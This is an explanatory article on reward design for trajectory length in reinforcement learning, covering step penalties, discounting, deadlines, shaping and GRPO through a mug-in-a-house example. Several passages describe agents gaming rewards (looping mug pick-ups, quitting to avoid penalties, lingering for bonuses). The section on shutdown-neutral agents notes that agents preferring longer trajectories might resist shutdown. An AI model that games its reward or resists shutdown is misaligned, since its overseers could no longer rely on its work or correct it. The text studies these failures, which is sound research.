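# Reward design for trajectory length and the shortcut strategies reinforcement learning agents learn

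## Reward, return and trajectory length

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated house or a set of software tools, and receives numerical scores for its actions. Training adjusts the agent so that it gets high scores more often. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots and language models, the programs behind chatbots. Language models now solve long problems in writing and operate software over dozens of turns.

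Reward designers usually care about speed as well as success. A robot that wanders for an hour costs more to run than one that finishes in a minute, and long written reasoning costs more than short. Designers therefore add length pressure, which is any feature of the reward or the training set-up that makes a shorter attempt score higher than a longer one with the same result. Examples include a penalty for each step, a discount on later reward, a deadline and a penalty on the length of a text. An agent under this pressure may learn to search and plan better, but it may instead learn to skip whatever takes time, such as looking for something out of sight. Telling these outcomes apart requires some terms, most of which can be introduced with one small example.

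### A mug in a three-room house

An agent stands in the kitchen of a three-room house. Its task is to put a mug on the kitchen table. The bedroom and the study each open only onto the kitchen, so the agent must go back through the kitchen to get from one to the other. The mug is in plain view on the kitchen counter in half of all attempts, in the bedroom in a quarter, and in the study in a quarter. When the mug is not in the kitchen, nothing there shows which of the other two rooms it is in.

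The state is all the facts that matter at a given moment, which here are where the agent is, where the mug is, and whether the agent is holding it. An observation is the part of the state that the agent can perceive, here what is in its hand and in the room it is in. An action is what the agent does in one step. It can go through a door, take the mug, put the mug on the table, or stop. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may pick a single action or give each a probability.

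An episode is one attempt from start to finish. In this example, it ends when the mug is on the table or the agent stops. The trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in an episode, and its length is the number of steps. For language models, people measure length in turns or in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time.

The reward is a number that arrives after each step. Somebody has to choose it: the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) makes a point of saying that the user designs the reward with the goal in mind. In the mug house it is 1 at the step that puts the mug on the table and 0 at every other step. That makes it an outcome reward, a single reward at the end that records success or failure. The return is the total reward of a trajectory τ:

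R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, counting from zero, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. When γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. When γ is below 1, each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so a mug that reaches the table on the nth step adds γⁿ⁻¹ to the return. *Dive into Deep Learning* introduces the discount because a trajectory that never ends could otherwise have an infinite return, and then notes that a small γ encourages short trajectories. A small penalty per step also favours short trajectories, since every extra step lowers the return.

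For an agent that searches the bedroom before the study, the numbers are these:

| Where the mug is | Share of attempts | Actions | Steps | Return at γ = 1 | Return at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen counter | 1/2 | take, put on table | 2 | 1 | 0.950 |
| Bedroom | 1/4 | bedroom, take, kitchen, put on table | 4 | 1 | 0.857 |
| Study | 1/4 | bedroom, kitchen, study, take, kitchen, put on table | 6 | 1 | 0.774 |

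The searching agent's average return is 1 without discounting and 0.883 at γ = 0.95. An agent that takes the mug when it is in view and otherwise stops at once averages 0.5 and 0.475, respectively. Searching therefore earns a much higher return in both cases, though discounting narrows its lead from 0.5 to 0.408.

### What the agent cannot see

A problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP, when the agent observes the whole state and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. In an MDP, the best action depends on the state alone. The mug house instead has partial observability, which means the current observation does not reveal everything the best action depends on.

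Suppose the agent finds the kitchen counter empty, goes to the bedroom, finds nothing there and comes back. The kitchen looks exactly as it did before, and the agent is still empty-handed. Going to the bedroom was sensible the first time, but now the agent should go to the study. It can tell the two situations apart only from the record of what has happened.

A reactive policy, which chooses each action from the current observation alone, has no such record. If the mug is in the study and the policy always goes to the bedroom when it sees no mug in the kitchen, it will shuttle between those two rooms until the episode ends. Tossing a coin at each visit to the kitchen to choose between the bedroom and the study would help. An agent that does this needs 6 steps on average to deliver an out-of-view mug, against 5 for an agent that remembers where it has looked. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*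 (2023) gives a smaller example of the same kind, in which the agent must tell apart two states that need different actions, and the best policy requires either memory or randomisation.

An agent with memory does not need the coin. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) notes that a partially observable MDP (POMDP) always has a deterministic policy that reaches the highest possible value, but that this policy typically depends on the entire history. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) defines the history as the agent's initial beliefs and every action and observation since.

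Policies that depend on whole histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps, as *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out, but a probability for each possible state, called a belief state, adequately summarizes a history. In the mug house, after the agent sees the empty counter, the belief state assigns the bedroom and the study a probability of one half each. After the agent sees the empty bedroom, the belief state assigns the study a probability of one, which determines the right action. Replacing histories with belief states turns the problem back into an MDP, though one with infinitely many states. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reports that computing an optimal policy for a POMDP is in general undecidable, which is one reason to settle for a policy that is good but not necessarily optimal.

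Language-model agents usually work under partial observability. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out requests in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. A typical task is to move one alarm earlier and switch off the others. The model receives its tools' replies but never the full state of the apps. It has the history available when it chooses each action, though a trained policy may not use it.

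### How training changes the policy

In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and θ stands for its adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Policy-gradient methods let the agent make attempts, score them, and shift θ accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the whole family to one line:

Δθ ∝ Ψₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

The factor after Ψₜ is the direction to move θ to make action aₜ more likely in state sₜ (or given the history, under partial observability). Ψₜ is a score for the outcome. If it is positive, the update makes the action more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

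The simplest version is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992 and which needs no model of the house. The agent completes an attempt, and the algorithm computes the return from each step onward. It then adjusts the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likens this to supervised learning in which the correct answers are the agent's own actions, weighted by how good they turned out to be.

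An outcome reward also doesn't identify which actions mattered. Suppose the mug is on the counter, and the agent walks into the study and back before putting it on the table. With γ = 1, the detour is reinforced as much as taking the mug, and the four-step attempt earns the same return as the two-step one.

Raw returns make a noisy score, and in the mug house they are never negative, so failures would produce no push at all. Most methods therefore use an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's average from the same position:

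A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average return from situation s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the average return after taking action a there. Suppose an agent facing an empty counter stops at once half the time and otherwise searches until it finds the mug. At γ = 1, V is 0.5. Going to the bedroom has an advantage, Q − V, of +0.5, and stopping has one of −0.5, so training makes searching more common. Subtracting V leaves the update correct on average and reduces its noise.

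But V has to come from somewhere. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, trains a second network to estimate it, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. The advantage of attempt i is

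Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and every token of the attempt receives it. With 64 answers per question, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

In the mug house, a group might be four attempts with the mug in the study. If one succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Every step of the successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.5, and every step of the failures gets −0.5. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy, a problem that Ma and colleagues designed *ProCredit* to fix. Every advantage is also zero if all four succeed, as long as the reward depends only on success.

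Length pressure breaks that tie. Suppose all four attempts succeed, three in 6 steps and one in 10, and each step subtracts 0.01 from the return. The three faster attempts have returns of 0.94, and the slow one has a return of 0.90. These differences are small, but so is the standard deviation, 0.02, and dividing by it gives the slow attempt an advantage of −1.5. This is as large in magnitude as the advantage of the lone success in the earlier group, so a step penalty of 0.01 may affect training more than its designer expects.

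### The intended task, the optimal policy and the learned policy

Descriptions of what an agent "learned to do" often conflate three things. The intended task is what the designer wants done, such as getting the mug onto the table from wherever it was. The optimal policy has the highest average return under the reward as written, over the situations that occur in training. The learned policy is the one that training produces.

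When the reward is wrong, the optimal policy differs from the intended behavior. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 each time the mug touches the table but forgets to end the episode after the first touch. The optimal policy is then to keep picking the mug up and putting it down for as long as possible. More training would only bring the agent closer to this policy.

The learned policy also differs from the optimal policy for other reasons, the most basic being that training can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. If an untrained agent completes a search for an out-of-view mug in one attempt out of a hundred, all attempts in a group of eight fail about 92% of the time, leaving GRPO with no learning signal. Taking a mug in plain view succeeds early and often, so that habit is reinforced first. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from an alignment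 research group, uses the phrase "rich-get-richer dynamics" in its analysis of how the starting point affects training. Methods that estimate Q directly also have this problem. *Dive into Deep Learning* warns that when the agent gathers experience from too few kinds of situation, its estimates become poor everywhere, including in the situations it visited.

In a subtler case, the learned policy is optimal in training but still fails the intended task. If the mug was on the counter in every training house, "find the mug" and "go to the counter" earn identical returns. Even without length pressure, an agent may then learn to go to the counter. This is a shortcut, a strategy that scores well in training by using a regularity that may not hold elsewhere.

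Goal misgeneralization occurs when such an agent stays capable in a new setting but appears to pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contrasts the intended objective, which is the reward used in training, with the behavioural objective that the agent appears to optimise afterwards. In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and could pick up the order by watching an expert partner, but it learned to follow the partner. When paired with a partner that took a wrong order, it steered skilfully around the obstacles but collected a large negative reward, while an agent acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from incompetence in an unfamiliar setting. In the mug house,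 an agent that ignores the study may be unable to search, or it may be able to search but have learned to do something else.

Length pressure can enter at more than one of these points, and it is easy to miss in one case from the *ProCredit* experiments. Ma and colleagues scored each attempt by its success plus partial credit for the checks it passed, with no term for length. They proved that for a solvable task the policies with the highest expected score are exactly those that always succeed. But when dividing credit among the turns of an attempt, they tried a discount factor of 0.95 as well as 1. With the discount, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of the groups in which every attempt succeeded. Recomputing the credit for the same attempts without the discount lowered that share to between 5% and 16%.

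Training with the discount lowered success on the standard AppWorld test from 71.5% to 68.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model, from 78.2% to 68.2% at 9 billion and from 78.7% to 65.1% at 35 billion. Each figure averages three training runs, which differed by several points, so the drop at 4 billion is weak evidence and the other two are stronger. On hard tasks, the 9-billion model went from 31 turns to 24, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%. Ma and colleagues say the harm occurs on medium and hard tasks, where the models skip necessary steps, but the 9-billion model also lost almost 7 points on easy tasks.

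In that experiment, the learned policy changed even though the designers still wanted the same tasks done and the same policy still had the best score for a whole attempt. A penalty per step or a deadline changes the reward or the task itself, and may change the optimal policy too. When a designer rewards speed, which changes: the intended task, the optimal policy or the learned policy?

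## Step penalties, discounting and time limits compared

How strongly an agent is pushed to finish quickly depends on how the designer rewards speed and on how an episode can end. An outcome reward with γ = 1 gives every successful trajectory the same return, regardless of length. In the mug house, a policy that delivers the mug directly and one that first walks in and out of the study fifty times are therefore both optimal.

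Most designers want to rule out the pacing agent, if only to save time and money. Some also expect an agent to learn faster if it is penalized for every step. This can be true even when the penalty doesn't change the optimal policy.

### Four formulas

Write T for the number of steps in a trajectory, R for the reward for its result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and G for the return. A step penalty subtracts a fixed cost c for every step:

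G = R − cT

Discounting gives:

G = γᵀR

In the mug house, the exponent is T − 1. Switching between the two conventions multiplies every return by the same factor, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

A deadline of H steps leaves early successes alone and makes late ones worthless:

G = R if T ≤ H, and 0 otherwise

Researchers who build navigation agents, which must find their way to a place or an object in a building, often divide by path length instead. Their usual score is Success weighted by Path Length, or SPL, which Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2018:

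SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of test episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that succeeds by a route twice as long as necessary scores 0.5 for that episode. SPL is a test score, but a designer could also use it as a reward. It measures distance, so turning on the spot doesn't lower the score.

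The table gives the return of a successful trajectory under each formula, with c = 0.05, γ = 0.95, a deadline of 10 steps and a shortest path of 4 steps. It measures path length in steps instead of distance.

| Steps taken | Success only | Step penalty | Discount | Deadline | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.857 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.774 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.630 | 1 | 0.400 |
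| 11 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.599 | 0 | 0.364 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.377 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 40 | 1 | −1.00 | 0.135 | 0 | 0.100 |

The step penalty lowers the return by 0.05 at every step. The discount removes 5% of the remaining return at each step, so the fifth step lowers it by 0.043 and the fortieth by only 0.007. Under the deadline, the eleventh step removes the entire return, and no other step changes it. SPL falls steeply just past the shortest path length and then flattens out.

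The share of the reward lost to extra steps depends on the reward's size under a step penalty, but not under a discount. If the designer raises the reward for success from 1 to 10, the step penalty still subtracts 0.1 for two extra steps, which is now 1% of the reward instead of 10%. The discount still removes almost 10%. A step penalty therefore has to suit the scale of the other rewards, and changing one of them later also changes how much the agent will give up to save a step.

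The methods differ even more in how they score failures. A discount, a deadline and SPL all give a failed attempt zero, however long it took. A step penalty gives −0.05 to an agent that stops at once and −2 to one that searches for 40 steps and finds nothing, so giving up can become the best policy. Discounting favours long trajectories when the final reward is negative. If the agent is going to break the mug and lose 1 point, breaking it later makes the discounted loss smaller.

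In the mug house, SPL compares the agent with one that already knows where the mug is. An agent that looks in the bedroom first and then finds the mug in the study takes 6 steps instead of 4, so it scores 0.667. Its average over all attempts is 0.917, the highest possible for an agent that doesn't know where the mug is at the start. A deadline of 6 steps gives the agent enough time to check both rooms. With a deadline of 5, it fails whenever it looks in the wrong room first. With a deadline of 3, searching is pointless because even the direct route to the study takes 4 steps.

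With a deadline, the agent also needs to know how much time is left, because a room worth checking with 6 steps left may be pointless to check with 3. Without that information, the agent faces partial observability even if it can see every room. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, handle this by adding the elapsed time to the state.

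### When the best policy changes

When all policies succeed equally often, length pressure mainly favours the quicker ones. When quicker policies fail more often, it can make a less reliable policy score best. Suppose a hasty policy takes 4 steps but drops the mug on the last step in one attempt out of five, which ends the episode. A careful policy takes 10 steps and never drops it.

| Reward | Hasty | Careful |
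|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Step penalty of 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Step penalty of 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Discount, γ = 0.99 | 0.776 | 0.914 |
| Discount, γ = 0.95 | 0.686 | 0.630 |
| Deadline of 10 steps | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Deadline of 9 steps | 0.80 | 0 |
| SPL, shortest path of 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The hasty policy becomes optimal once the step penalty exceeds 0.033 or the discount factor falls below about 0.964. That is the right policy if, for the intended task, six steps of delay are worse than a one-in-five chance of dropping the mug. A designer who copied γ = 0.95 from another project has made the hasty policy optimal without meaning to.

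Discounting no longer favours speed when every episode has the same fixed length and the reward arrives only at the end. If each episode runs for exactly 20 steps, the hasty policy averages 0.8 × 0.95¹⁹ = 0.302 and the careful one 0.377, so the careful policy again does better, by the same ratio as without a discount. Adalat and colleagues prove that, for any fixed length H, the expected return is γᴴ times the probability of success, so whatever maximises one maximises the other. If the agent instead receives the reward as soon as the mug touches the table, discounting favours speed even when the episode continues to step 20.

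When success or failure ends the episode early, the expected return becomes the average of γᵀ over all attempts, with failures counting as zero. For a maximum length of H steps, Adalat and colleagues show that this average lies between γᴴ times the success probability and the success probability itself. They also give a rule for keeping the gap below a chosen amount ξ:

γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H)

For episodes of up to 50 steps and a gap of at most 0.05, γ has to be about 0.999. At γ = 0.95, a success on step 50 is worth less than a tenth of an immediate one. A designer who cares only about the probability of success can set γ = 1, which is safe here because episodes of limited length have finite returns.

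### Paying for steps and learning faster

The case for step penalties as a training aid goes back to the early 1990s. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) compared two ways of rewarding an agent that has to reach a goal. The first, goal-reward, gives 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, while the second, action-penalty, gives −1 for every step until the agent arrives.

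With a discount, and with no way to end the episode except by reaching the goal, the two versions agree on which policy is best. The discounted sum of T penalties is

−(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = γᵀ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ)

The last term is the same for every trajectory, and the rest is the discounted goal reward, γᵀ, multiplied by a positive constant. Any difference between the two versions must therefore come from how the agent learns.

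Koenig and Simmons studied Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. In their version, the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, and all estimates start at zero. Under the goal reward, they stay at zero until the agent reaches the goal, so it wanders at random, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states. Under the action penalty, an action's estimate drops to −1 the first time the agent tries it. Untried actions in that state still have estimates of zero, so the agent tries those before repeating any. It reaches the goal within a number of steps proportional to |A||S|², where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states.

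In *Exploration with and without a Map*, also from 1993, Koenig and Simmons asked whether a more sophisticated explorer could outperform Q-learning with a step penalty. With n states and no two actions in a state leading to the same place, their bound for Q-learning becomes proportional to n³. They found a layout in which any algorithm that has to discover what its actions do can need at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, so no algorithm improves on Q-learning's worst case by more than a constant factor. In some other layouts, though, keeping a map helps a lot. The step penalty makes Q-learning explore methodically but doesn't make it plan, and in one layout with 41 states Q-learning can need 3,990 steps or more. An agent that builds a map as it explores and uses it to reach untried actions needs at most 689.

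*The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) showed that changing the starting estimates also makes the problem tractable, without a step penalty. For example, suppose every estimate starts at 1, with the goal reward and γ = 0.95. Trying an action lowers its estimate to 0.95, while untried actions stay at 1. The agent then explores just as it would under the penalty, because in both cases it is optimistic about untried actions.

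The result therefore may not hold for GRPO and other policy-gradient methods, which have no table of optimistic estimates for a penalty to lower. The proofs also assume that the agent can always tell which state it is in and that each action always has the same effect in a given state. The first assumption fails if, for example, a kitchen looks the same to the agent before and after a fruitless trip to the bedroom.

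Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, gave a different explanation of why the penalty helps. They began with about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid. About 5,000 of these made the intended policy optimal, but Q-learning learned that policy at very different speeds depending on the reward function. Among other factors, they examined the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. If the gap is tiny, a small error in the value estimates can make the agent choose the wrong action.

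They tested this on a chain of 60 states, with the agent starting at the left end, the goal at the right end, and γ = 0.95. The smallest action gap was 0.0024 under the goal reward, 0.0485 under the step penalty and 0.0509 with both together. These figures match a short calculation for the left end of the chain, where the goal is 59 steps away. Wasting a step there multiplies the discounted goal reward by another 0.95, which lowers the return by 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0024. Under the penalty, the wasted step adds one more −1 at the end of the trip, which lowers the return by 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485. The agent learned faster with the penalty, alone or combined with the goal reward, than with the goal reward alone.

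The penalty's gap is 20 times as large, but a designer could get the same gap by raising the goal reward from 1 to 20. (Sowerby and colleagues kept all rewards between −1 and 1.) A bigger goal reward would not help with the exploration problem that Koenig and Simmons described, because every estimate would stay at zero until the agent found the goal. The chain experiment changes both the size of the gap and how the agent explores, so it does not show how much of the speed-up comes from each.

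### Minimum-time tasks on robots

Roboticists use the term minimum-time task for one that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared this reward with two others in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, using Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that must bring its fingertip to a target. The guiding reward gave a penalty proportional to the distance from the target and +1 for each step inside it. The contact reward gave +1 for each step inside the target and nothing otherwise. They trained 30 agents with each reward on an easy and a hard version of the task, then tested all of them in episodes of 5,000 steps.

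| Average result | −1 per step | Guiding reward | Contact reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to reach the target, easy | 18.5 | 56.9 | 49.6 |
| Steps to reach the target, hard | 43.0 | 70.2 | 72.4 |
| Steps spent on the target, easy | 4,492 | 4,174 | 4,033 |
| Steps spent on the target, hard | 4,289 | 4,007 | 3,825 |

The agents penalized for each step learned more slowly and more erratically than those trained on the guiding reward, but their final policies were better. On the hard version of the task, they scored higher even when measured by the guiding reward. Koenig and Simmons's 1993 analysis would suggest the opposite result, but the goal reward it considered gave no hints along the way, whereas the guiding reward gives the arm a hint at every step.

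The other two rewards also encourage the arm to be quick, because arriving sooner lets it spend more of its fixed 1,000-step training episode collecting +1s. Some of the advantage of the minimum-time policies may instead come from how their training episodes ended. An episode ended only when the fingertip reached the target almost at rest, and the agents trained with the other rewards struggled to stop there.

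Two other features of the set-up favoured the step penalty. First, the agent could not avoid further penalties by failing. When it ran out of time, the arm moved to a new starting position, but the target stayed where it was, the step count continued and the agent received an extra penalty for the reset. In one worked example, an agent times out three times at 100 steps, loses 20 for each reset and then succeeds in 25 steps, for a return of −385. Second, the agent did not have to search for the target. Each observation included the direction and distance from the fingertip to the target, so a reactive policy was enough.

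Vasan and colleagues then tested two physical robot arms and two small mobile robots. Using camera images and a constant negative reward, the robots learned their tasks from scratch in two to three hours. The best early predictor of success was how often the untrained policy reached the goal by accident, which fits the point that training can only strengthen behaviour that occurs.

That accident rate depended heavily on the time limit. In Ball-in-Cup, where the agent has to swing a ball into a cup, an untrained policy succeeded about 47 times in 20,000 steps when the environment reset every 10 steps, 14 times when it reset after every step, and less than once when it reset every 5,000. Very short attempts end before much can happen, and very long ones leave the agent stuck in a useless position. This kind of time limit is a training device. It differs from a deadline in the formula above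 because a late success still counts. Papers often use the same words for both, so it helps to check what happens to the agent when time runs out.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers who want faster learning and the same optimal policy have a method with a proof behind it. Ng, Harada and Russell published it in 1999 under the name of potential-based shaping. Shaping means adding rewards for progress along the way. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a number, usually higher for states nearer to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

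F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the mug house, let Φ be 0.5 while the agent is holding the mug and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1. Picking up the mug earns 0.5 and letting go of it anywhere loses 0.5, so an agent that repeatedly picks it up and puts it down gains nothing. If each pick-up earned a bonus of 0.5 with no deduction for letting go, the same agent could collect reward forever.

The cancellation holds for any trajectory and any potential. The extra rewards of a T-step trajectory add up to

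[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does every other middle term, so these terms cancel and the sum telescopes. If the designer also sets Φ to zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent has no influence over where it starts, so the returns of all policies shift by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. From any later state s, Q(s, a) likewise falls by Φ(s) for every action a, so the order of the actions doesn't change.

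Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that adding any extra reward without this form changes the optimal policy in at least one environment.

A step penalty does not have this form. With γ = 1, potential-based rewards around any loop must sum to zero, but a step penalty gives −2c for a trip from the kitchen to the bedroom and back. With γ below 1, the penalty comes close, because a constant potential of c/(1 − γ) produces exactly −c at every step except the last. The potential has to fall to zero when the episode ends, which would subtract c/(1 − γ) on the last step, while a step penalty subtracts only the usual c. In effect, the step penalty adds a bonus for ending the episode, worth γᵀ · c/(1 − γ). This bonus made the action penalty equivalent to a goal reward in Koenig and Simmons's analysis. With c = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, the bonus before discounting is 1, the same as the reward for the mug.

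With a step penalty, an agent avoids further penalties by ending the episode. This encourages it to succeed sooner if success is the only way to end the episode, but also encourages it to quit if it can stop without succeeding.

Shaping can help a training method that scores each step separately, because the agent gets credit for taking the mug before it has delivered anything. But it has no effect on a method that compares the total returns of attempts from the same start, as basic GRPO does. Shaping shifts every return in the group by the same −Φ(s₀), which cancels when the algorithm subtracts the mean.

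Keeping the right policy optimal doesn't guarantee fast learning. On a 60-state chain, Sowerby and colleagues softened the step penalty from −1 to −0.7 at every third state, as a small reward for progress. The intended policy was still optimal, but the agent learned more slowly than with no intermediate rewards. Rewards that rose as the agent neared the goal sped up learning.

### Rewards that remove the preference for length

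A designer may instead want an agent that has no preference about how long its trajectory is. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* so that agents would not resist shutdown. Their agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. It picks a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length. A discount can still make it prefer to finish tasks early within the chosen length.

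Their reward function, DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), makes the agent replay one gridworld, a small maze with coins, without remembering earlier rounds. Pressing a button lengthens a round. In round i, a coin worth v earns

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) · v/m

Here λ is between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect at its chosen length. Repeating a length lowers the reward, so the forgetful agent does best by choosing lengths at random.

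Thornley and colleagues' agents scored 0.99 on neutrality, which measures how randomly an agent chooses its trajectory length, while ordinary agents scored 0.20. On usefulness, the share of available coins an agent collects at its chosen length, their agents scored 0.90 and ordinary agents 0.94. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested agents trained with PPO on unseen gridworlds. Their agents scored 0.75 on neutrality and 0.74 on usefulness, while ordinary agents scored 0 and 0.67.

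In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this usefulness score ignores what the agent gives up by choosing a short round. However many coins the long round offers, a neutral agent skips it half the time, so the loss has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but they reject that measure because an agent that did well on it would prefer longer trajectories and might then resist shutdown.

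## When a step penalty makes giving up the best policy

A step penalty applies even when an attempt fails, so an agent may lose less by stopping immediately than by trying. The penalty at which this happens depends on how long a real attempt takes and how often it succeeds.

### The quitting threshold

Suppose quitting takes one step, while an honest attempt takes n steps and succeeds with probability q for a reward of 1. With a step penalty of c and no discount, quitting returns −c and trying returns q − cn on average. Quitting is better when

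−c > q − cn, which means c > q/(n − 1)

With q = 0.9 and n = 10, quitting is the best policy for any step penalty above 0.1. If the task takes 100 steps, the threshold drops to 0.009, so a penalty that works well on short tasks can make quitting the best policy on long ones. When attempts vary in length, n is the average. The same comparison applies partway through an attempt, using the remaining steps and the current chance of success.

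In the mug house, delivering a visible mug takes 2 steps, so the threshold is 1. Delivering an out-of-view mug takes 5 steps on average, so the threshold is 0.25. With a penalty between these values, the best policy is to fetch the mug if it is in view and otherwise give up. An agent that does this is maximizing its return, though an observer might think it can't search or never learned to. Navigation agents that stop before finding their target may be responding to the same incentive.

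Discounting alone never makes quitting the best policy if the only reward is a positive one for success. Quitting earns 0, while trying has an expected return of qγⁿ⁻¹, which is above 0 for any positive q and γ. The difference can be tiny, though. For a 100-step task with q = 0.9 and γ = 0.95, it is less than 0.006, which noise in training could easily hide. Quitting can also be the best policy if failed attempts are penalized and quitting isn't.

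Training can also teach an agent to quit when the penalty is well below the threshold for a competent agent. Suppose all four attempts in a GRPO group fail, with one quitting after a single step and the other three searching for 10 steps. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the returns are −0.01, −0.10, −0.10 and −0.10. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the attempt that quit an advantage of +1.5, as large as that of a lone success in a group of four. An untrained agent has a q close to zero, so its quitting threshold is close to zero too. If it learns to quit at this stage, it stops producing the successes that would teach it to keep searching. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) makes a similar argument about tool use, warning that strong penalties early in training may teach a model to avoid tools instead of learning when they help.

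### A grid with a good exit and a bad one

The standard textbook example is in the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (third edition). An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall in one square. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Every other square gives the same reward, R, and rewards are not discounted.

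| Reward per step, R | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Reach the +1 exit without any risk of the −1 exit |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round, with a small risk |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 exit and risk slipping into the other |
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |

Six other policies are best for other values of R.

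Under the most cautious policy, an agent in the bottom right corner, directly below the −1 exit, keeps walking into the bottom wall until it slips left. That takes 10 moves on average. Trying to walk left takes about 1.1 moves but has a one-in-nine chance of ending in the −1 exit. The extra 8.9 moves are worthwhile only if the penalty for each is less than about 0.022, which matches the book's threshold.

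At the other extreme, when the reward per step is R = −1.6284, the best policy from the start is to go straight to the −1 exit, according to the square-by-square policy in the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021). That exit is four moves away, and the +1 exit is five. Because the agent sometimes slips, each square of progress takes 1.25 moves on average. The extra square therefore lowers the expected total reward by about 2.04, slightly more than the 2 points that separate the exits.

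According to a hint in an exercise from the same chapter, the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with R. That value is the policy's average exit reward plus R times its average number of steps. As R falls, the best policy can change only to one with fewer steps on average and a lower average exit reward. The same linearity explains the quitting threshold, which is the value of R where the line for a 1-step policy crosses the line for an n-step policy.

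### Agents that linger

When R is positive, the agent in the grid never leaves, because it collects reward for as long as it stays. In the mug house, a bonus of 0.05 per step at γ = 0.95 adds up to 1 over an endless episode, as much as the reward for delivering the mug.

Both problems have appeared in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's example trajectories instead of a hand-written reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent's reward is calculated from D. Even before the discriminator has learned anything, one common formula, −log(1 − D), can encourage long episodes because it is never negative, while another, log D, can encourage short ones because it is never positive.

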